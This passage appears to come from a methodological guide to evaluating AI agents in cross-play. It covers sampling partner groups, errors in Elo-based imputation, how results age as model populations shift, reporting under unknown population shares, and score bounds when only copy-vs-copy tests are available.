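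To rank many models, a tester can run only a sample of the possible groups. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* compares 12 models in three-player matches across ten games. The models can form 220 trios, or 1,320 if seats matter, in each game. The study ran 48 matches per game, with each model appearing 12 times and equally often in each seat. If the pairs were spread evenly, each pair of models met about twice per game. This may be enough to estimate how a model does against the others overall, but not to detect that it fails with one particular partner.

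Filling the empty cells with predictions from a rating system such as Elo can produce large errors, because it assumes a single scale of strength. Balduzzi and colleagues compared three Go programs, two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Elo ratings gave one AlphaGo version a 59% chance of beating the other, but it won 30% of the time. The ratings also predicted the wrong winner between that other version and Zen. The problem may be worse in cooperative tasks, because two strong models can still fail together if their conventions are incompatible. A tester who fills in cells should mark them as predictions and check some with real runs.

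### How results age

A cross-play table describes specific model versions. The results for one version may not hold for its successor, as Claude's conduct in Emergence AI's two studies suggests.

The bound for missing partners also helps testers decide when to repeat a test. If new models take over a share s of encounters and the rest of the mix stays the same, the expected score can rise or fall by at most s. If new models account for 5% of encounters, the old score is still useful. If they account for 40%, a score of 0.69 could now be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.81, since the old partners contribute 60% of 0.69, or about 0.41, and the new ones can add at most 0.4.

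Testers can update their results with less work by keeping a few partners fixed. If a new model plays the same tasks with the same partners in the same seats as the old one, differences in the results come from the new model or from chance. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* did this for three simple game-playing programs, changing only the program between sets of matches. Open-weight models work well as fixed partners because a provider can change a hosted model. But fixed partners gradually stop resembling the agents in use, so testers should also include current agents as partners and report results for the two groups separately.

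Results for the same training method aren't necessarily comparable across studies. The first Melting Pot study ranked V-MPO first, OPRE second and A3C third. The second study ranked A3C first, under a new name. The researchers had added scenarios and changed the computing setup, but they mainly attribute the new ranking to giving A3C a component for handling large differences in reward, which V-MPO already had.

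### Unknown shares

Developers seldom know the shares in advance. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and rival systems, or the majority if they sell well, and the fraction could change overnight if a competitor recalled its vehicles.

The simplest response is to publish the whole matrix so readers can apply their own population shares. A tester can also report the expected score for several plausible populations, including some where the model is rare and some where it is common, and state where the ranking changes. For the three models above, reporting that B beats C only when B is more than twice as common as A is more useful than giving a single ranking.

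Some scores combine several measurements, which requires another set of weights. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models in mixed-motive games, recalculates its ranking under four other weightings and finds that the top three models stay the same. It also lists each model's identifier, so others can tell which version the researchers used.

The tester should also report the instructions, tools, speaking orders and number of runs, and explain how unfinished conversations were handled. Sun and colleagues scored these on the best answer proposed before the turn limit, reported how often they occurred, and checked that leaving them out didn't change the main result. If there is a gap in the scores, the tester should report whether they checked its cause, for example by retraining agents from the situations that arose in cross-play.

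### What to report after a copy test alone

Some developers can test their agent only against copies of itself because they lack the money or access to use rivals' models. They should say that the result applies to a same-model population and estimate how much of the agent's work will take place in such a population.

If copies make up a share s of the agent's encounters and its copy score is c, then its expected score lies between s × c and s × c + (1 − s), again on a scale from 0 to 1. For model A, with a copy score of 0.9 and a share of 0.2, the range is 0.18 to 0.98, so the copy test barely narrows down the expected score. If model A worked with copies 95% of the time, as it might inside one company, the range would be 0.855 to 0.905, and the copy test would be nearly sufficient.

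The developer should also state whether the agent trained by self-play, because a copy is then the partner it practised with. The other figures to report depend on the task. In a two-player zero-sum game, a copy is always an even match, so the developer should train an opponent to beat the agent and report how much that opponent wins. In bargaining, the developer can report how the agent does against scripted partners that concede nothing or demand an unequal split. For shared resources, the developer should report how often the copies all act at once, as well as the average score.

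Most developers also have other partners readily available, such as their own earlier models and copies of the agent with different instructions or tools. These are imperfect substitutes for unfamiliar agents, since models from one developer may share habits. A large drop in score with these partners is a strong warning, but a small drop doesn't show that the agent will work well with a rival's model.
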